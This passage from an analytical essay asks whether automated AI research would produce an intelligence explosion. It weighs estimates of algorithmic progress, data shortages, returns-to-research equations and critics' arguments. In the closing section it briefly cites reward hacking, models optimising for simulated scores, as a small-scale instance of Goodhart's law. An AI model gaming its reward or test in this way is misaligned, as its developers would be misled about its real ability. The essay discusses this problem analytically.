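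Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this gain. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. By training small models with and without specific inventions, and using published estimates for others, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest appeared only as compute grew. The Transformer, the architecture behind current models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed about 352-fold. Their estimate of the total improvement was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year.

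That total is an extrapolation to about 100,000 times the compute of their largest LSTM experiments. Changing the difference between the two architectures' slopes by 25% in either direction could move the total to as little as 485-fold or as much as nearly 36,000-fold. The growth rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all share one improved Transformer design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Because the design never changes, the 63% growth comes from building larger models and is no basis for forecasting new inventions.

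Later estimates are mostly higher and cover more of the training process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores, which reflect some post-training, and its main method gives about 6x a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures for the whole process, 3.5x and 10x. The 10x figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Ho, who was also a lead author of the 2024 study, stresses that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The choice of figure matters a great deal for forecasts, because over three years 3x a year compounds to 27x and 10x a year to 1,000x.

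### How much of the gain came from better data?

Millidge thinks better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points out that Qwen3, a Chinese open model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's larger training set included vast amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, close to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Millidge admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes" and that he offers no detailed evidence.

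He also proposes an experiment in which a lab takes training recipes and datasets from 2022 and 2025 and trains a model on each of the four combinations, using the same compute. If the old recipe with new data came close to the best result, he would be right. The two improvements might also depend on each other, so that neither helps much alone, and their contributions couldn't be cleanly separated. The lab would have to choose its benchmarks carefully, because new data written to resemble a benchmark will raise scores on it. No such experiment with frontier datasets seems to be public.

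The nearest evidence is a comparison of web datasets by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), which Gundlach and colleagues cite. Most older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and Li, Fang and colleagues reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. That is far too little to explain the 22,000-fold figure. But these were all collections of web text, while Millidge is mainly talking about artificial data aimed at particular skills. Ho and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and measured the prediction of ordinary text, which extra maths problems would barely improve. Data could therefore have contributed little to the 3x a year they found and still account for most of the progress since. In that case, forecasts that use 10x depend more on better data than forecasts that use 3x.

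Some of the measured gain may also be unavailable to the company with the best model. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it depends on already having a better model. Distillation can't explain all the measured progress, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left distilled models out and still found fast progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) adds a further reason for caution, finding that extra scale was enough to explain the entire rise in top benchmark scores from Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while better software mainly let much smaller models match earlier results.

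The table gives a rough estimate of the yearly gain that would remain if human-derived data stopped contributing completely. The result depends on the share of each year's gain that came from this data. The calculation treats that share as fixed and measures gains on a logarithmic scale.

| Share of past gain from human-derived data | If the past rate was 3x a year | If it was 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
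| 25% | 2.3x | 5.6x |
| 50% | 1.7x | 3.2x |
| 80% | 1.2x | 1.6x |

At 10x a year, a 100-fold improvement takes two years. It takes four years if half of the yearly gain (on a log scale) disappears, and ten if 80% does. Assuming a complete stop is too pessimistic, since companies have other ways to improve data, but the table shows why forecasters need to consider where past gains came from.

### Does better efficiency reduce the need for data?

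Davidson replies that software improvements reduce the need for data, so progress doesn't depend on a growing supply. The experiments behind those improvements don't depend on one either, because researchers can reuse the same data each time.

However, the estimates above measure savings in compute. For a language model, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A threefold saving could come from using a third of the data, a third of the weights, or about 1.7 times less of each. If the whole saving comes from the weights, the company needs as much data as before.

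One of the two big gains that Gundlach and colleagues identify increased the need for data. Early scaling rules favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the amount of text and the number of weights in equal proportion, which meant training smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 this change was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute, assuming developers had followed the earlier rules.

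Ho and colleagues tried to separate savings in data from savings in model size. Their statistical model includes an "effective" quantity of data,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year, $Y_0$ is a reference year and $\beta'$ is the rate of improvement. The same number of tokens counts for more each year. A matching formula covers the number of weights. Their fit attributed most of the progress to data. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a reason to think data won't become a bottleneck, but Anson Ho treats the same result as consistent with Millidge's claim.

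Both interpretations fit the formula. A thousand tokens can count for more either because the algorithm learns more from each one or because someone chose better tokens. If human sources run out, only the improvement in algorithms is sure to continue. Ho also calls the result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

So far, companies have kept adding data even as training has become more efficient. The largest models are now trained on roughly a hundred times as much text as GPT-3 was. They may not need this much, since a company with plenty of text has little reason to use less. But Davidson himself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. His case for the steep view depends on AI researchers making large gains in sample efficiency, and the historical record offers less support for that than the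 figures of 3x or 10x a year suggest.

### When does internet text run short?

If current trends continue, the stock of internet text will not grow fast enough after 2028 to sustain today's pace of AI progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The projection comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

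The date when human text runs out depends more on how fast datasets grow than on how much text exists. Suppose the largest dataset holds 30 trillion tokens and grows 2.5-fold a year. It would reach Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens in about two and a half years. If the true supply were twice as large, reaching it would take only nine months longer.

The projection also dates from June 2024, a few months before o1, and companies have since put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Davidson thinks limited text already reduces what companies gain from larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text. The overall pace held up because reinforcement learning made up the difference. A shortage of text in 2028 might be just as hard to see in the results if companies can get enough useful tasks for reinforcement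 learning.

### How can a company make data better than its experts?

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a company can easily get from human expertise or from things people have built. Examples near the ceiling include an expert's recording of how to design an experiment and a task in which a model must rebuild a complex piece of real software. A good undergraduate's demonstration is below it. Davidson accepts that the concept is vague, since quality has many aspects and differs between fields.

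While a model is still worse than the people and software it learns from, companies improve its data mainly by extracting knowledge that already exists. They filter out bad web pages, rewrite good ones in many forms, and hire better experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Scale AI has moved from crowds of casual workers to people with professional credentials. These methods stop working once the model surpasses its sources, and AI then has to construct better data from scratch.

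Reinforcement learning can already produce data better than human data when the grader doesn't cap scores at human performance. If a task rewards a model for making a training program run faster, the model can beat the fastest version any engineer has written, and its successful attempt becomes new training data. Davidson points out that human experts build such environments today.

A model can also produce better training examples by thinking for longer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 20% of the time when it answers quickly, but 80% of the time when the company lets it work for hours, try several approaches, criticise them and keep the best. The company removes the dead ends and trains a successor on the finished solutions. If training goes well, the successor can do quickly what took its predecessor hours. It then gets the same long working time on harder problems, and the cycle repeats.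 Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

The method doesn't have to be expensive. At the prices Mechanize assumed, 64 long attempts cost $480, which is within the range that vendors charge for a task. But the cost rises steeply when better answers are rare. If only one attempt in a thousand improves on the existing data, each good example costs $7,500, and the company still has to recognise it.

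The large gains from longer thinking that Ord estimated came from a maths competition, where everything the model needs is in the question. A model that thinks for a week about which experiment to run may produce a better argument, but somebody still has to run the experiment to find out whether the choice was good. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about AI research than about fields such as biology, because AI agents can quickly test many changes to their own software. But this applies much less to the large bets that make research taste valuable than to changes that show their value in a short experiment, so data on taste is likely to stay near the human level for longest.

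### What if AI invents methods nobody has written about?

Current models have learned the Transformer well because people have written about it millions of times, in tutorials, forum answers and working code. A technique that AI invents would have no such literature. Davidson argues that AI could match human researchers on today's methods and then fall behind them again on its own inventions. He calls the extra effort needed to make up for the missing literature a "paradigm tax".

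Davidson thinks that adding an AI's paper about a technique it invented to the next model's training data would help less than one might expect. A model that needs many examples won't learn much from a single paper, and the inventor may not understand the technique well, just as Einstein understood general relativity less well in 1917 than people do now. Models often learn less from artificial data than from human data, and the company would have to generate a large and varied collection of examples. It could also improve the model's ability to learn from a few examples or from documents it reads while working. If none of this were worthwhile, the company could avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best ones.

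This argument assumes that AI still learns much less efficiently than people do when it reaches parity. That is likely if parity comes soon, since weak learning from small amounts of data is one of the clearest differences between AI and people today. Even so, the lack of existing literature should slow AI only a little for most inventions. A slightly better optimiser, for example, uses familiar mathematics and code, and a researcher can explain it in a page. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a few large changes produce most of the gain, and the missing literature would matter most for those changes.

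Some evidence suggests that companies can at least partly make up for the lack of public material on new methods. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose to over 80% by May 2026. Much of that code presumably uses internal tools and methods that public tutorials don't cover, so the models must be learning them from the code itself, internal documents or extra training. But a model can write correct code for a new method without understanding the method well enough to see where it will fail or what to try next.

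Using a new technique also produces records of its use. If thousands of AI agents run experiments with an AI-invented architecture, the next model can learn from their successes and failures. The early records would come from systems that barely understood the architecture, so they would need filtering against experimental results. The records could still accumulate much faster than the human literature on the Transformer did. Davidson expects the tax to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, and to disappear once AI can master an idea from a few examples.

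### Is either cost visible yet?

Davidson qualifies his own point about the ceiling by noting that data in many areas has been getting closer to the human level for some time. If efficiency has kept improving as fast as before in those areas, which he considers plausible, the ceiling can't matter very much. He doesn't cite a measurement of this, and existing estimates can't provide one because they mostly combine all kinds of skill into a single rate and largely leave out post-training, where companies use most of their expert-made data. Public figures for training compute since 2024 are also uncertain.

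Epoch AI offers weak support for the caveat. It observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies were already paying for expert-level work by then, so better data was apparently still producing gains near the ceiling.

But the gains are easiest to see in maths and coding, which also have the best automatic graders. Those graders can help models keep improving after experts have nothing left to demonstrate, but they don't help with choosing research problems. Financial modelling would be a better test of Davidson's ceiling, because bankers can supply expert examples but no program can fully judge whether a financial model's assumptions are sensible. If progress in financial modelling slowed as the examples reached expert level while progress in maths continued, the ceiling would be real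 and would matter most for skills that are hard to grade.

The paradigm tax is harder to observe, because nobody has reported an AI-invented technique as important as the Transformer. A lab could estimate it using an old technique. It could train a model only on text from before the technique became popular, give it the original paper, and ask it to design and debug experiments using the technique. The tax would be the gap between its results and those of a similar model trained on all the later literature. The lab could then test how much the gap shrank when the first model was also given tutorials and worked examples written by AI.

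## Would progress speed up or slow down once AI does most AI research?

A paradigm tax would make each advance harder, but later advances could still come faster than earlier ones. Once AI does most AI research, better AI adds to the research workforce, but the remaining improvements take more work as the easy ones run out. On the steep view, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, while on the gradual view the difficulty grows at least as fast as the workforce, partly because useful data becomes harder to get.

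### How steep are the forecasts?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known steep scenario. In the scenario, as a co-author summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

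The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026, it expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian. The forecasts then shortened, with Kokotajlo's own median for an "Automated Coder" moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project's next update made only a small further change.

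The largest shift came in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group as saying that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Its members also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had previously been about 2030. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

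A single report moved Lifland's median by three years, so these dates are fragile. Whatever the date, the group thinks AI could go from taking over AI research to automating all office work within about a year. Other forecasters have been more doubtful about acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey about effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Experts gave a median 20% chance that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. Both groups answered before the evidence that changed Lifland's mind appeared.

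### When does automated research accelerate?

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, give the most explicit calculation behind the steep view. They first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models.

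A larger workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because research also gets harder. Economists often describe both effects with one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^a A^{1-b}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research effort. The number $a$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $a$ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The number $b$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

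$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = R^a A^{-b}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as $A$ rises. Growth stays steady only if $R^a$ rises as fast as $A^b$, in which case efficiency doubles $a/b$ times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio $a/b$ is $r$, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate it from historical growth in efficiency and effort.

After full automation, the research workforce consists of AI systems. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ (and choosing units so that the constant is 1) gives

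$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{a-b} = A^{b(r-1)}$$

If $r$ is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-b(r-1)}$ times as long as the last. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research and the AI workforce keeps growing.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for $a$ and 1.01 for $b$, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

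The result is sensitive to $r$. The table below repeats the calculation with $b = 1$ and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Efficiency gain needed for tenfold faster progress | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | never happens | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never happens | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 100,000-fold | 31 months |
| 1.5 | 71% | 100-fold | 14 months |
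| 1.9 | 54% | 13-fold | 9 months |

At the low end of the estimates, with $r$ at 1.2, software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient before progress was ten times faster. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. If efficiency stopped improving after a 1,000-fold gain, progress would peak at about four times today's pace. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits must eventually push $r$ below 1. They also warn that the equation fails when extended too far. With their own numbers, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months.

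### How well does anyone know r?

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 understates the uncertainty around each estimate. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

The estimates may also be biased. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses useful work in neighbouring subfields. Computing power also grew quickly during the period they studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have depended on larger training runs. That would make their estimate of $r$ too high for a period when the stock of chips stays fixed. On the other hand, $r$ could be higher than estimated, because Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and that one brilliant researcher may be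 worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Growing spending on data creates the same problem as growing compute. If companies bought better data each year and the calculation counted only researchers, it would attribute gains from the data to the researchers. The resulting estimate of $r$ would be too high for a future in which people can't supply better data. The size of this bias depends on how much past progress came from data, which is the unresolved question behind Millidge's argument.

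### Does the data handicap stay constant?

Chan and colleagues leave data out of their equation for simplicity. Data problems can enter it as a handicap $h$, the factor by which they lengthen each doubling:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{A^{b(r-1)}}{h}$$

In Forethought's article, Davidson treats $h$ as constant, so the ratio between one doubling time and the next doesn't change. But if $h$ grows by a factor of $q$ with each doubling, each one takes $q \times 2^{-b(r-1)}$ times as long as the last.

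The next table is an illustration with $b = 1$ and $r = 1.5$. The sizes of the handicaps are invented.

| Months for each successive doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Constant 50% handicap | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Handicap grows 1.2-fold each time | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Handicap grows 1.5-fold each time | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

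With a constant handicap, each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the handicap grows 1.5-fold with each doubling, each one takes 1.06 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. In this example, the handicap has to grow by more than 41% per doubling to stop acceleration. That threshold is 15% if $r$ is 1.2 and 87% if $r$ is 1.9. If $r$ is at the low end of the estimates, data problems therefore need to worsen only slightly with each doubling to stop acceleration.

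Davidson's reasoning works best for problems that begin once and then stay constant, such as the human-quality ceiling. But task costs rise and signal becomes scarcer over time, which could make $h$ grow.

Davidson could reply that $r$ already includes any past trend. A handicap that grows steadily with efficiency has the same effect as a larger $b$, since both make improvements harder to find as software gets better. If data was already becoming harder to obtain in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, their estimates partly account for it. Only a handicap that grows faster than it used to would lower $r$ further. This reply has merit, but data budgets also grew during those years, so the estimates may not reflect the full difficulty.

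### Which data problems would get worse?

Whether the handicap grows depends largely on who does the data work. If AI systems write the tasks, check them and build the graders, that work speeds up along with the rest of AI research. Davidson expects this, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible. They suggest that better filtering of web text was a one-time gain, while post-training data may be easier to expand and automate.

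If people still have to do some of the work, that part won't speed up when software does. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, including one month in which everything else waits while human experts check tasks. If checking still takes a month for each doubling but the other 3.5 months shrink as they would with $r$ at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes 1.9 months, and more than half of that is checking. No doubling could take less than a month, so progress would eventually stop accelerating, although one doubling a month would still be extremely fast. If the checking took 1.5 times as long with each doubling, because the tasks kept getting harder for people to judge, progress would speed up briefly and then slow down, with successive doublings taking 4.5, 4.0, 4.0, 4.6 and 5.9 months.

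During a software intelligence explosion, the human hours that tasks require would matter more than their price. If progress takes only months, a company can't train many new experts, however much it pays them.

Scarcer signal mostly means using more compute, but better software generates more text on the same chips. The handicap grows if rollouts lengthen faster than software reduces the compute needed per token. If rollouts kept lengthening fivefold a year and software cut the compute per token to a third each year, a rollout would need about 1.7 times as much compute each year, or 1.4 times as much with each doubling of efficiency. That growth is almost exactly the limit for acceleration when $r$ is 1.5. If software instead cut the compute per token to a tenth each year, rollouts would need less compute over time and the handicap would shrink.

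This comparison is very rough. The 3x and 10x a year figures measure savings in training, which may differ from savings in generating text. Companies also let rollouts lengthen while they were adding chips, and they might be more careful with a fixed supply. Still, the comparison shows that growth in rollout length matters only relative to growth in efficiency.

Gains soon stalled in the published self-play experiments, which looks more like a growing handicap than a constant one, although AI researchers would also be working on better training methods. A lack of data on research taste could also be a growing handicap if judging new ideas requires ever larger experiments. The handicap would stay constant if better software reduced the compute needed for an experiment of a given size as fast as the experiments grew.

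An AI company could measure whether its data handicap is constant or growing by tracking the share of its research effort that goes into data. By some guesses, about 20% of the companies' compute goes there now. If that effort only solves data problems, it lengthens research by a factor of 1.25. If the share stayed near 20% while AI took over the work, the handicap would be constant. If it rose to 40% and then 60% over two doublings, the factor would rise to 1.67 and then 2.5, growing by a third and then by half. Nobody outside the companies has figures for this share over time.

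### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more human staff or chips. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms. Capability also depends on training compute and data, so if good data runs short, better algorithms may produce less capable AI than they otherwise would. In a longer version of the model, more capable AI also earns the company more money, and the company spends some of it on data, which could ease the shortage.

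They estimate how strong the feedback has to be in three steps:

1. They set the return to research effort at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Here effort includes computing power as well as people.
2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Models have gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The researchers assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
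3. They calculate how much extra research effort each point must produce. With a return of 1, a doubling of efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard, so research effort must also double to keep up. If 4.5 points have to double research effort, each point has to raise it by about 15%.

The feedback was probably below the threshold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think the staff overestimated. They add that a gain on people's own tasks usually raises total research output by less, since labour is only one of the inputs.

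The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Using Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year instead of 3x in the first step would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research effort could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

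An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If, hypothetically, each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3% and each of the last eight by 15%, the total would still be about fourfold, but the latest models would already be at the threshold. The researchers think the effect is increasing, and they say their estimate doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

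The calibration contains no term for data, because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. If better data caused many of the past gains in efficiency, and those gains become harder to get, the return to research falls and the threshold rises. At a return of 0.7, each point would have to raise research effort by about 22%. A future measurement of 15% would then look like the start of an explosion but be below the threshold.

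The calibration also treats each company as if it were alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a whole industry can accelerate even when none of its companies could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 more at that company and, through papers and staff who change jobs, 0.4 more at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, which is above the 1 needed for improvements to sustain themselves, although neither company reaches that level alone. Algorithms probably spread between companies more easily than training tasks do, because companies pay vendors extra to keep the tasks exclusive.

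### Could progress speed up and then stall?

Progress could also speed up temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think one is likely because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute needed for that process by a factor of ten, the total falls to 55% of what it was. If AI cuts it by a factor of a hundred, the total falls to 50.5%. The total can't fall below half until AI can improve the other process too.

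A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. If the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips already use half the hardware's capacity, perfecting them would only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new architectures. Data problems could produce the same pattern. AI might quickly improve the skills that a company can train with automatic graders, while data on research judgement accumulated slowly. For several months this would look the same as the start of an intelligence explosion, but progress would then stall on the skills for which the company had too little data.

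Burtsev reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, improvements compound if the further progress each one produces outweighs the increasing difficulty of research. But if a given approach to AI has a limit, research becomes steeply harder as AI nears it, and the compounding stops. A major discovery can move the limit and start the process again. So if AI keeps finding new approaches quickly, overall progress might not be gradual, even if progress within each approach is.

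### Which limits have nothing to do with data?

Solving every data problem wouldn't guarantee acceleration. Davidson himself thinks a shortage of compute could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. The Transformer's history suggests that some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In Forethought's article, he considers that progress might have been half as fast without growth in training compute, which would halve $r$. Halving Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 gives about 0.7, at which each doubling would take 24% longer than the last.

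Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why progress might still speed up. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and might find them.

Experiments also need chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited evidence available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that way, because results from small runs only sometimes hold for large ones.

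Training time also limits the pace of progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, and an improvement can't help with research until it is part of a working model. In Burtsev's model, if a generation takes six months and each improvement leads to twice as much improvement in the next generation, gains can double at most every six months, however many researchers there are. Companies could shorten the cycle by repeatedly updating one model through post-training, but this would require a steady supply of new tasks.

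### Why does Lambert expect "lossy" self-improvement?

Nathan Lambert thinks AI will improve itself without causing an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that an explosion requires that AI can keep improving its successors, that each improvement is larger than the last, and that no efficiency is lost. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

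Lambert argues that improving narrow scores is a different skill from research judgement, since the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed how he worked. Extra training tasks would do little to develop research judgement if each one rewarded a single number.

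He also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from supervising three or four. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful assignments a day. The agents are also copies of similar models, so they tend to try the same things. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

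Here $p$ is the share of the work that $n$ agents can divide among themselves. If $p$ is 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times faster and 10,000 agents make it just under ten times faster. So Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up is impossible if a tenth or more of the work, measured by the time it takes today, still has to wait for a few people. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars of compute, although he considers this a smaller source of friction.

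An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports him on parallel work. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a workforce ten times larger or faster ought to help. But adding copies of a model may help less than losing 90% of a company's staff would hurt, because the staff have different ideas and the copies may all have the same ones. Faster agents would still help with work that has to happen in sequence.

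A reader of Interconnects replied that new models will make much better artificial data, starting with maths, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity of research. The argument is plausible for maths and code but weaker against Lambert's main example, because no program can determine which of two models with different strengths is better overall.

The most direct reply to Lambert is that AI's judgement is improving too. His limits apply while people supervise the agents and choose the direction of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding the next step in existing work. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But Lambert already expects AI to take over much of that work, and his forecast depends more on whether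 AI can discover the next major approach after reasoning models.

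## Would skill at AI research carry over to other fields?

An AI system could become good enough to choose the next major approach in AI research and still know very little about running a hospital or negotiating a contract. On the steep view, it would soon learn such things. Tom Reed, who doubts that AI companies can collect the data they need, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that superintelligence in other fields would not quickly follow even if AI companies fully automated their own research. He thinks the system would have to learn slowly, by working in the real economy.

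### Why Reed thinks AI has to learn on the job

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He points to how uneven AI models are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet lose at tic-tac-toe and be far from able to practise law. This is mostly a fair observation about existing models, although some habits, such as checking one's work, carry over between tasks.

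Reed adds that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. The internet is full of writing about jobs but contains few records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training on the other text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, making models good at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even 10 billion hours would cost $500 billion at $50 an hour. He thinks most other jobs are in that position now. He calls this premise partly a guess, and outsiders can't check what data the companies hold.

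Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help here, as with research skills, because the data doesn't exist. For most jobs that is an exaggeration, since models can learn something from manuals, emails and finished work, which human trainees start from too. Data from practice with feedback is usually missing, but someone could still collect it.

Reed also doubts that AI could create the missing practice by simulating the work, so he concludes that most of the data will have to come from using AI throughout the economy. He allows that an AI company could rebuild parts of the economy, for example by opening factories and giving the workers cameras and motion sensors, but that would take a long time and a lot of money. This prediction depends heavily on his doubts about simulation.

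### Goodhart's law, and what only a market can reveal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an AI company builds a simulated restaurant to test how well its models manage one. At first, a model that scores well probably knows something about restaurants. But after the company has tried thousands of training methods and kept the ones that raise the score, the highest-scoring model may mainly know what simulated customers like. Reward hacking is a small-scale version of this problem. Reed expects the problem to affect a whole research programme, so that scores rise steeply inside the data centre while ability outside it barely changes. He calls this a Goodhart singularity.

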